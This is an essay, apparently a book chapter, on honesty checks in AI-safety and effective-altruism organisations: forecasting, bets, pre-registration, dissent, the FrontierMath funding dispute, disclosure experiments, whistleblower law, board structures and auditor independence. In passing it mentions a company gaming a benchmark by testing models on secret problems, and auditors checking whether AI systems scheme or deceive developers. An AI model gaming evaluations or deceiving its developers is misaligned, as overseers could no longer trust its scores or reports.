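Oaths can't help people who sincerely believe something false. For them, the simplest habit is to write a dated note of what they think, how confident they are and why. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the chances they had given to events they believed had happened.

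Written reasons work better if the writer doesn't know what the reader wants to hear. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded from a 1999 review of experiments that people who expect to justify their views to an audience think more carefully and self-critically if they don't know the audience's opinion. If they do know it, they tend to shift their own views towards it. A grant application to a funder with well-known opinions may therefore contain careful reasoning that only supports those opinions.

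Forecasts do more to keep a group honest, because events can show that they were wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 20 per cent chance expects a score of 0.16 if they say so, and about 0.18 if they say 5 per cent to sound moderate.

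Scores can also reveal bias in a convenient direction. A charity might forecast, with 80 per cent confidence each time, that 40 of its own projects will succeed, and then see only 24 succeed. If its confidence were justified and the projects were independent, a success rate that low or lower would occur only about 0.3 per cent of the time. With ten projects, it would occur 12 per cent of the time. A small organisation may therefore need years of forecasts before anyone can distinguish self-deception from bad luck.

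The evidence for this habit is fairly good. In a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011, Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, with or without brief training in probability. Training and teamwork both made people more accurate. But the questions were about near-term events, such as elections and conflicts, and the forecasters had no organisation to protect.

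Forecasters can also improve their scores by choosing easy questions. A forecast of extinction that comes true can't be scored, because no one will be left to do it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked some short-term forecasts by people who had also estimated the risk of extinction, and found no clear relationship between how accurate they had been and how worried they were. Good scores are a reason to trust someone's judgement about next year, but they aren't enough to show who is right about the end of the century.

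### Bets and conditions set in advance

Betting makes overconfidence expensive, and it can also expose claims that people make without believing them. John Bullock and colleagues found in 2015 that small payments for correct answers reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions by more than half. Much of the apparent disagreement had been a show of loyalty. But money may do less to correct sincere mistakes, such as those of the debaters described earlier, who remained biased even when offered a larger prize.

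Nobody who bets on human extinction can collect if it happens. The economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky got round this in 2017 by having Caplan pay $100 immediately. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030. The bet is weaker evidence of how worried Yudkowsky was than it seems. If he could invest the $100 at 3 per cent above inflation for 13 years, he would break even at a 27 per cent chance of extinction, and someone who needed cash might accept the bet at a lower probability.

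A single bet also depends heavily on luck. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive within ten years, and lost. Later analyses found that Ehrlich would have won in many other ten-year periods.

People can decide in advance what would change their minds, which stops them from redefining success when the results arrive. The best evidence that this matters comes from medical research. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large heart-disease trials funded by an American government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome before starting, only 2 of 25 did. Other things about the trials may have changed too, but such a large drop is hard to explain unless some earlier researchers had picked the outcome that looked best.

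Registration works partly because outsiders can compare the final paper with the original plan. A group that only promises itself to stop under certain conditions can change those conditions when they become burdensome, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The conditions also have to be observable, as in "We will close the programme if fewer than 15 of the 40 participants are working in the field after two years" rather than "if it stops having an impact".

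### Real dissent

All these habits can fail if everyone in the group makes the same mistake and nobody points it out. Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups containing a sincere dissenter with groups containing one of three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led the others to think of more and better solutions than any version of the devil's advocate did. People may take an argument less seriously if they know the speaker was told to make it, and a devil's advocate can stop arguing as soon as the job is done.

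The experiment measured the ideas people produced, not whether a group under pressure gives up a cherished project. An appointed critic may also be better than none. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone.

Even one dissenter can make it easier for others to speak. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people often agreed with a group that gave obviously wrong answers about the length of lines. They agreed far less often when one other person gave the right answer. A dissenter should be especially useful against deference, because they can point out that five people who agree are all relying on one report. They may be less useful against the shared denial in Bénabou's model, where everybody has already seen the bad news.

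To get sincere dissent, a group can hire people who already disagree and avoid punishing them for it, since assigning someone to dissent doesn't make the dissent sincere. It can also have members write down their views before a discussion, so that they don't just follow the first speaker. These measures are difficult to apply in a community where a critic's friends, housemates and funders all believe the same thing.

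Team forecasting and dissent have been tested in groups, though mostly with volunteers or students who had little to lose. The evidence for oaths, dated notes and payments for accuracy comes mainly from individuals, and the evidence for setting conditions in advance comes from medicine. Bets between colleagues and the three honesty rules are recommendations. No controlled experiment has tested any of these practices in organisations that work to prevent extinction.

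### The cost of suspicion

A group that takes deception seriously may become too suspicious. In his November 2025 essay *Paranoia*, Habryka tries to explain why intelligent, well-informed people often make bad decisions when others are trying to deceive them. He starts with the economist George Akerlof's model of a used-car market in which some cars are "lemons" with hidden defects.

In a hypothetical market of 100 cars, a good car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, and its owner won't sell for less than $8,000. A lemon is worth $2,000 to a buyer, and its owner will accept less. Buyers can't tell the cars apart, so they offer the average value. With 10 lemons, that is $9,200, and everyone sells. With 30 lemons, the offer falls to $7,600, so the owners of the 70 good cars withdraw. Only lemons remain, and they sell for no more than $2,000. Each lost sale would have made the buyer and seller $2,000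 better off between them. The market fails once more than a quarter of the cars are lemons, even though most sellers are honest.

Something similar could happen to research. A funder who can't tell careful reports from exaggerated ones will discount them all. Researchers who refuse to exaggerate then get less than their work deserves, and some leave.

A buyer can pay a mechanic to inspect a car, and a funder can ask an expert. But Habryka imagines a car salesman who also owns the inspection business and the company that certifies the inspectors. He thinks there is no clear solution against competent adversaries who anticipate each check. He describes three ways people respond, and considers all of them often appropriate but far from ideal.

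Some people shut out information. Habryka says he ignored almost everything from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, after he decided early in the Covid pandemic that it was lying about masks. He was sure it still employed good scientists, but he couldn't tell which to believe. Institutions do this too, by accepting only approved sources. The CIA analyst Samuel Adams concluded that the United States faced about 600,000 enemy fighters in Vietnam. A senior colleague refused even a reduced figure of 500,000 because it "wasn't official", and the government settled on 299,000. Accepting only official figures protects an institution from some false numbers, but it can shut out an accurate warning.

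Other groups purge the people they distrust. In 1947 President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees, and the search for communists that followed harmed many innocent people. But some of the suspects really were spies. Decoded Soviet messages published in 1995 showed that Julius Rosenberg, executed with his wife Ethel in 1953, had spied, though many Americans had thought the couple innocent or their sentence too harsh. Habryka thinks a new chief executive may be right to dismiss most of the staff of a badly dysfunctional organisation. But the people who survive a purge may be the most skilful schemers.

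People can also become unpredictable and vindictive so that nobody can plan around them. Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to think he might do anything, including use nuclear weapons. This can deter an enemy, but colleagues and allies can't plan around such a person either, and they may become more guarded.

Unnamed, the essay's most detailed critic, thought the examples didn't fit the model. In Unnamed's view, spies entering the government caused nothing like the withdrawal of good cars from a market, and Nixon was making a threat, not struggling to work out what was true. Unnamed also doubted that there were just three responses, and thought paranoia usually involves believing one's own side too easily while distrusting someone else. Habryka agreed that spies fit the model badly and said he would have liked to explain the Nixon example better. He defended the Covid example and said the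 car market was only the simplest case of a broader problem. In his experience, people in such situations usually respond in all three ways at once.

Other readers disputed Habryka's account of the CDC. One argued that the agency's early advice on masks came at least partly from a long-standing scientific mistake about how viruses spread through the air. If so, Habryka treated an error as a lie, which is a risk of suspicion.

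These criticisms weaken the essay as a general theory, but its warning that suspicion does harm still holds. One reader pointed out that a cult can deliberately encourage distrust of the outside world until members believe only the cult. Habryka agreed, and added that the methods people use to steady themselves can be used against them. Another reader relied mainly on recommendations from friends. This takes little effort and is often sensible, but if everyone in a small field does it, newcomers struggle to get a hearing and friends' mistakes spread unchecked.

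Habryka's principle is "Do not be the kind of actor that forces other people to be paranoid." For an advocacy group, that means making its claims easy for strangers to check, even strangers who already suspect it of lying. When a reader suggested open courts as a remedy for spying and subversion, Habryka called them one of the best tools available. A public hearing lets the accused answer and everyone else see the evidence, so people have less need to act on rumours.

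## Organisational checks and outside scrutiny

People can let honest habits lapse, so organisations also need ways for others to notice. Most begin by asking people to declare their interests. An employee who is still worried can complain internally, go to the board or tell someone outside. Auditors may find problems that no employee has reported.

### OpenAI's money and the FrontierMath benchmark

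In November 2024 Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch kept most of the problems secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored 25 per cent, when the previous best was 2 per cent. The same day, in a new version of its paper, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. Epoch had not publicly mentioned the connection before.

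In January 2025, a contractor on the project complained about this in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contractor thought most contributors had expected only Epoch to hold the problems and run the test. There were more than 60 contributors, according to The Decoder, and they had signed agreements to keep the problems confidential.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside for independent tests. Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November launch but received only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract had never prevented Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was paying for their work,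 but many of them did not know.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted in a comment on the contractor's post that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Some readers wanted this in writing, but a contributor doubted that it would help, since nobody could easily check. Others pointed out that a company can benefit without training on the problems, by testing dozens of small experimental models on them and keeping whichever changes raise the score. Some mathematicians may have thought they were helping the world notice dangerous AI, without realising that they were also helping a company build better AI.

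Besiroglu also wrote as if the set-aside problems already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician said elsewhere that Epoch was still developing them. The mathematician personally believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, it scored about 10 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives several innocent reasons why Epoch's results might differ from OpenAI's, including more computing power and a different selection of problems. The secrecy still did damage, because it gave people reason to doubt a result that may have been sound. Fortune (2025) advised readers to scrutinise whatever OpenAI released next.

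In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that the organisation had told contributors about OpenAI's funding only if they asked. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access and name its funders before release. Epoch now discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access alongside the results. It also reports that xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 but had no confidentiality agreement or say over publication. FrontierMath scores remain commercially valuable, and in September 2026 OpenAI introduced its new model in *GPT-6 Astra* partly by citing a 98 per cent score on the benchmark's hardest problems.

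### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether to take part. But disclosure may not help someone who has to use advice from a person with a conflict of interest.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. Of the 147 students, some were advisers, who could examine each jar closely. The others were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from a metre away, read an adviser's suggestion and estimated the jar's value. Estimators earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, while others earned more when it was too high.

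| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser gains from high estimates, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Student's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Student's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more when the students knew about the conflict, and the students didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. The average estimate in the last column looks almost perfect only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Students generally undervalued the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought their estimates closer to the true value, which makes the experiment harder to interpret. The fall in pay after disclosure narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

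Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people advised on or estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500 on average. Those who gained from high estimates suggested $236,137 without disclosure and $255,394 when they had to disclose this incentive by hand. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that the people they advised again earned less with disclosure.

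Advisers may exaggerate to offset the scepticism they expect. They may also feel that listeners who have been warned are to blame if they are misled, which is a form of moral licensing. In a further study, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone after a disclosure.

A later replication of the house experiment found the same extra exaggeration, but little sign that disclosure changed the estimates. The combined results of the two experiments still suggested that people lost money. An experiment on financial advice found no extra exaggeration. Sceptics also object that the laboratory disclosures make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is trying to mislead. The evidence suggests that disclosure can backfire but doesn't always.

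Disclosing a conflict of interest can also put pressure on the listener. In one experiment Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two dice games with different prizes, and some advisers gained only if people chose the worse one. When advisers recommended the worse game, 52 per cent of people followed the advice if the conflict was not disclosed, and 81 per cent if it was. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt that refusing it would amount to calling the adviser corrupt. Letting people decide in private, or after a delay, reduced the effect. A donor who is told over dinner about a conflict of interest should probably wait until the next day to decide.

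Disclosure works better when advisers can still avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, had people advise strangers on how many dots in a large grid were filled in. Advisers could choose to be paid for accurate estimates or to gamble on a larger payment for estimates that were far too high. When they had to disclose this choice, 33 per cent took the conflicted payment, compared with 63 per cent when they did not. The strangers were right 35 per cent of the time with disclosure and 14 per cent without it. In another experiment, voluntary disclosure also discouraged conflicts, but the people being advised always knew when an adviser had chosen not to disclose.

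Epoch might have benefited most from a rule requiring it to name its funder to every contributor before they wrote a problem. The rule would have given Epoch a stronger reason to refuse OpenAI's terms. Disclosing the funder in the acknowledgements, after the contributors had finished, could not affect Epoch's decision to accept them.

Even complete disclosure can leave a conflict of interest in place. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy publicly disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This was unusually frank, but readers could not judge how much those relationships had influenced the decision. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, argues that policies should try to resolve conflicts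 instead of only revealing them. In a case like this, someone outside the household could make the decision.

### Complaining inside the organisation

Complaints can reveal things that nobody has declared. In 2015 the Centre for Effective Altruism appointed a contact person for problems in the movement, and it later built up a community health team. People can confidentially report harassment, a badly run organisation or a person they distrust to the team. The team can advise them, speak to the accused and ban people from the Centre's conferences. It can't make anyone give evidence, and other charities are free to ignore it.

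The team's independence came into question in February 2023, when Time magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in the movement. A trustee of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre, then identified himself as one of the unnamed men in the article, apologised and resigned from the board. The team's contact person, who worked for an organisation he helped to oversee, said that she had known about the incident since 2021 and regretted parts of how she had handled it. An outside investigator for complaints about trustees and senior staff would have avoided this conflict of interest.

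Confidentiality protects people who complain, but it also prevents everyone else from seeing whether the team treats a well-connected person more gently than a newcomer. The team could publish anonymous totals, though in a small community even a brief description may identify somebody. Totals can also mislead, because reporting rates differ. An organisation with 20 incidents where staff report 10 per cent of them will record two complaints. Another with 10 incidents, where staff trust the system and report 60 per cent, will record six and look three times as bad.

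After the FTX fraud, Effective Ventures returned about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. It also decided to turn its projects, including the Centre, into separate organisations with their own boards. A small group that included the team's contact person published advice for boards and guidance on raising concerns.

Larger proposals failed. In early 2023 a group of anonymous members asked for ordinary members to have much more say over funding, but the main funders kept control of their grants. Others wanted a public inquiry into what the movement's leaders had known about Bankman-Fried and how they had treated people who raised doubts. The law firm Mintz had investigated a narrower question, and Effective Ventures published only a short account of the firm's findings. Rebecca Kagan, who had left the board of Effective Ventures' American arm, wrote in April 2024 that its response to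 FTX had been inadequate and that a proper investigation was still needed. An inquiry would have been expensive, and honest witnesses might have worried about lawsuits. Without one, the movement has had to rely mostly on individual recollections, often from people with reputations to protect.

AI companies have their own reporting channels. An Anthropic employee described one in 2024, in the comments on Habryka's accusation about non-disparagement agreements. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the company's responsible scaling policy from a private device, through an outside company's website. Reports went by default to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then in charge of the policy. Staff who distrusted him could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

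Other commenters asked who would hear a complaint about either Amodei. The employee thought both would give critics a fair hearing but agreed that the arrangement could be uncomfortable, and offered to suggest adding another director. An anonymous reporting line gives people little protection if the only person able to judge a complaint is close to its subject, and it can't hide the identity of someone who reports a fact that only three people knew.

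People who raise concerns through official channels sometimes suffer for it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company gave him a formal warning after he sent its board a memo criticising its security, and that the memo contributed to his dismissal in 2024. OpenAI said his raising those concerns did not lead to his departure. Outsiders can't determine which account is right without the company's records.

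The broader evidence for internal reporting is encouraging. In a 2020 study of records from a large supplier of reporting systems, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that companies whose staff used the systems more later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Well-run companies may get more reports because their staff trust them, so the reports may not have prevented the lawsuits. But the result is still evidence against treating a large number of complaints as a sign of failure.

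The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in its 2024 survey that tips uncovered 43 per cent of frauds, roughly three times as many as internal audits did, and that more than half of the tips came from employees. The survey covers only discovered frauds, most of them involving stolen money or false accounts. Missing money can show up in the accounts, but if a research director overstates how much a project has reduced the risk of extinction, the accounts will still balance and a colleague may not know that anything is wrong. Tips should work best for deliberate deception, such as hiding a failed safety test, and much less well for beliefs that the whole office shares.

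### A board that can remove the founder

A complaint about an organisation's leader has to reach someone who can dismiss the leader. The directors need the legal power to do this and information that doesn't pass through the leader's office, and they must be people who would not lose their income or friends by acting.

The OpenAI board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within five days. Many of the employees who threatened to leave stood to lose a lot of money if the company fell apart, because a sale of their shares was pending. The directors gave the staff no evidence that might have persuaded them. A board in that position needs a successor who has agreed to serve, an explanation it is willing to publish, and some idea of how investors and senior staff will respond.

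Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. A safety committee can stop the release of a model, and California and Delaware can object if OpenAI breaks the conditions it agreed with them. However, nearly all the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board, so they were mostly supervising themselves. The agreement with the states required slightly more separation between the boards within a year, starting with the head of the safety committee, who sits only on the Foundation's board.

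Anthropic keeps the two groups further apart. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small body whose members have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust's special class of shares lets it elect some of the directors, and that number rises over time to a majority. The trust doesn't run the company, and although it doesn't dismiss the chief executive itself, a board with a majority of its appointees could.

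| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the company's directors | The Foundation, at any time | The trust, for the seats it elects |
| Separation from the company's board | Almost the same people at first | Trustees are separate from the directors |
| Main weakness | The directors largely supervise themselves | A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without its consent |

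Anthropic's structure is better designed in this respect, but outsiders know less about how it would work in a crisis. In the discussion that Habryka started, a commenter asked Anthropic to publish the full trust agreement and promise to announce any major change to it. The size of the shareholder majority needed to remove the trustees' powers is especially important, because the trustees have little influence over investors who can easily remove those powers. The trust was also slow to use its powers. The employee who described the reporting line expected the trust to have chosen a majority of the board by late 2024. By May 2025, when it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, it had chosen two of the five directors. It has appointed more since.

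Trustees with no financial interest in a company can still be close to the people who run it. The first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included Paul Christiano, who had worked with several of the company's founders at OpenAI, and Zach Robinson, who was then running the American arm of Effective Ventures. They knew far more about AI safety than most corporate directors, but they also had more reason to avoid conflict with people they would keep meeting.

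Studies of ordinary companies suggest that a board's independence from its chief executive matters. Michael Weisbach found in 1988 that boards dominated by outsiders were more likely than others to replace a chief executive after poor results. Jeffrey Coles and colleagues reported in 2014 that boards made up largely of directors who had joined after the chief executive were less likely to dismiss one who was doing badly, even when those directors were formally independent. Neither study shows how directors would respond to a founder who had misled them about safety while the company was making record profits. They would have no poor results to prompt them, so they would depend even more on what staff told them directly.

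### Telling people outside

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to reveal that they had promised this. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign, although he believed he would lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI dropped the clause, released most former employees from their promises and let Kokotajlo keep his shares.

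Anthropic's case, which Habryka raised a few weeks later, was milder. McCandlish replied that the company had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, had never tied them to shares people already owned, and had begun removing them on 1 June. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he had seen explicitly forbade it. A former employee confirmed that their agreement had explicitly forbidden it too, but thought McCandlish might not have known this.

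A company founder pointed out that both clauses appear in standard severance templates, and that an employee who refused would lose only a few weeks' or months' extra pay. That makes a deliberate plan to silence critics less likely. But the effect on the public is similar, because readers who see no complaints from former staff can't tell whether those staff were satisfied or had promised to keep quiet. Suppose that 20 people leave, 10 of them have serious worries, and each of those 10 has a 50% chance of speaking out if free to do so. About five would speak out. If eight of the 10 have signed, only about one would, and the public might reasonably but wrongly conclude that little was wrong.

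Laws can make such promises unenforceable and punish retaliation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects staff of frontier AI companies who report a serious danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a suitable manager. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update the person each month on their response to the report. But the new protection covers only employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds a falsified test would have to rely on older California law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

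European law protects a wider range of people, including contractors and former staff. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. People can report to their employer or directly to the authorities, and may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. If an employer punishes them, it must prove it had another reason. The main gap is that the rules protect only people who report a breach of law. A company could drop a voluntary safety promise without breaking any rule, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

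Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. The bill would protect people who report dangers to public safety as well as breaches of federal law, and employers could not make them sign away that protection. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. The bill would help most in states without a law like California's.

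Legal protection doesn't make whistleblowing safe. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In most cases where an employee whistleblower's name became public, the employee said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Employees revealed far more frauds in industries where the government rewards people who expose false claims for public money. When an AI researcher warns about a catastrophe that hasn't happened, there is no stolen money to fund a reward, and the researcher may have to look for their next job among the former employer's friends.

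### Who pays the auditor

Whistleblowers can report only what they see. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators. On 29 September 2026 they also joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House accord that includes internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An evaluator inside a company can see unfinished models and internal disagreements that never reach a published report. How much this helps the public depends on who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they need permission to publish.

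A company that picks and pays its own auditor gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client pays $1 million a year, and that honestly reporting a serious problem has a 50 per cent chance of losing the auditor the contract for five years. Reporting the problem then costs the auditor $2.5 million on average. If hiding it has a 5 per cent chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $20 million, hiding it costs $1 million on average. The auditor does better financially by hiding the problem, and to do so needs only to believe that it isn't very serious.

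Esther Duflo and colleagues tested changes to pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but according to independent measurements, 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers combined these changes, the results don't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid.

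This is the strongest evidence for any of the checks on an organisation, but smoke is easier to measure than whether an AI system would deceive its developers. Someone auditing an AI system may follow every agreed procedure and still miss the danger. Repeating another team's tests also requires access to the model, which the company controls.

Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies whose models they test. METR has said that it doesn't accept money from AI companies for its evaluations, though it does accept free access to their models. Relying on donors instead can also make an organisation dependent. Epoch AI's *Funders* gives the size of roughly $50 million in donations, of which about $48 million has come from Coefficient Giving since 2022. It also lists paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and says that Epoch invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor shares.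 This is a good disclosure. No single company could easily close Epoch by ending a contract, but losing Coefficient Giving's support would be much harder to survive.

Auditors also often know the people they audit. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Epoch, left to start Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. Besiroglu left Epoch to found Mechanize. These people hold quite different views despite their shared background, but an evaluator who writes a harsh report may be writing about a former colleague or a future employer.

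Research on auditors suggests that such ties can influence a verdict without any bribe. Yuyan Guan and colleagues found in 2016 that Chinese auditors who had attended the same university as a client's executives were more likely to give the company a favourable opinion. To reduce this risk in AI safety, a public body could choose evaluators by lot from an approved list, and teams could include people from fields such as computer security and aviation who don't expect to work for AI companies. These outsiders would need time to learn the subject, so combining them with insiders who understand the models seems better than relying on either group alone.

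Audits also need to be accompanied by rules about when a company must disclose incidents. In early 2023 a hacker stole information from an internal OpenAI discussion forum. The New York Times revealed the theft in July 2024 and reported that executives had told the staff and the board but not the public or the FBI. The executives thought wider disclosure was unnecessary because the hacker had not taken customers' data. Their judgement may have been reasonable, but they also had the most to lose from publicity. SB 53 now gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. However, its definition of an incident is narrow and would probably not cover a theft of internal discussions like the one in 2023.

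### Watchdogs over political donations

Political donations have even fewer checks, since a donor can't usually audit a candidate. In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raemon describes giving $7,000 to Alex Bores, a New York politician who had got an AI safety bill through the state legislature. Years earlier he had donated to Carrick Flynn, mainly because Flynn was an effective altruist, and had felt uneasy about it. He wants a group of donors that can support candidates and still criticise them.

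He worries about what he calls mutual reputation alliances, in which people recommend each other and keep quiet about each other's faults. The people who know whether a politician keeps promises have usually worked with that politician, and may fear retaliation or want a favour later. A donor who asks around will therefore hear mostly praise, even if nobody lies.

Raemon proposes that a few people act as watchdogs. They would investigate candidates privately while a campaign was still raising money quietly, then publish their findings so that others could check their judgement. Because anyone can claim to care about AI safety, they would look for a time when a candidate had given something up on principle, or for a useful bill the candidate had passed. They would separate what they had observed from what they inferred, and would not raise money for the candidates themselves.

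He thinks watchdogs should work as individuals, since members of an organisation feel pressure to protect each other's reputations. They should also watch whether the donors' group itself is becoming an ordinary political machine. People could use public prediction markets to forecast whether a politician will keep a particular promise, and the results would gradually show whose judgement deserved trust.

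The design resembles the better audits in that it separates the people who judge from the people who campaign, and lets others compare predictions with results. But Raemon doesn't say who would pay the watchdogs, and they would probably belong to the same small community as the donors. A watchdog working alone also couldn't easily defend a libel suit. Raemon suggests that a serious coalition could set aside money for legal defence, though he notes that more money would also make it more worth suing.

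A commenter doubted that breaking a public promise harms politicians much. Raemon agreed that the signal might be weak, but thought few politicians would say publicly that AI could threaten human survival, so those who did were at least taking some risk. Several watchdogs could test this in a small trial by separately predicting which promises a dozen candidates will keep over the next two years, sealing the predictions, and publishing them afterwards with the results. Donors would then find out whether the watchdogs knew more than each campaign's own supporters before trusting them with much money.
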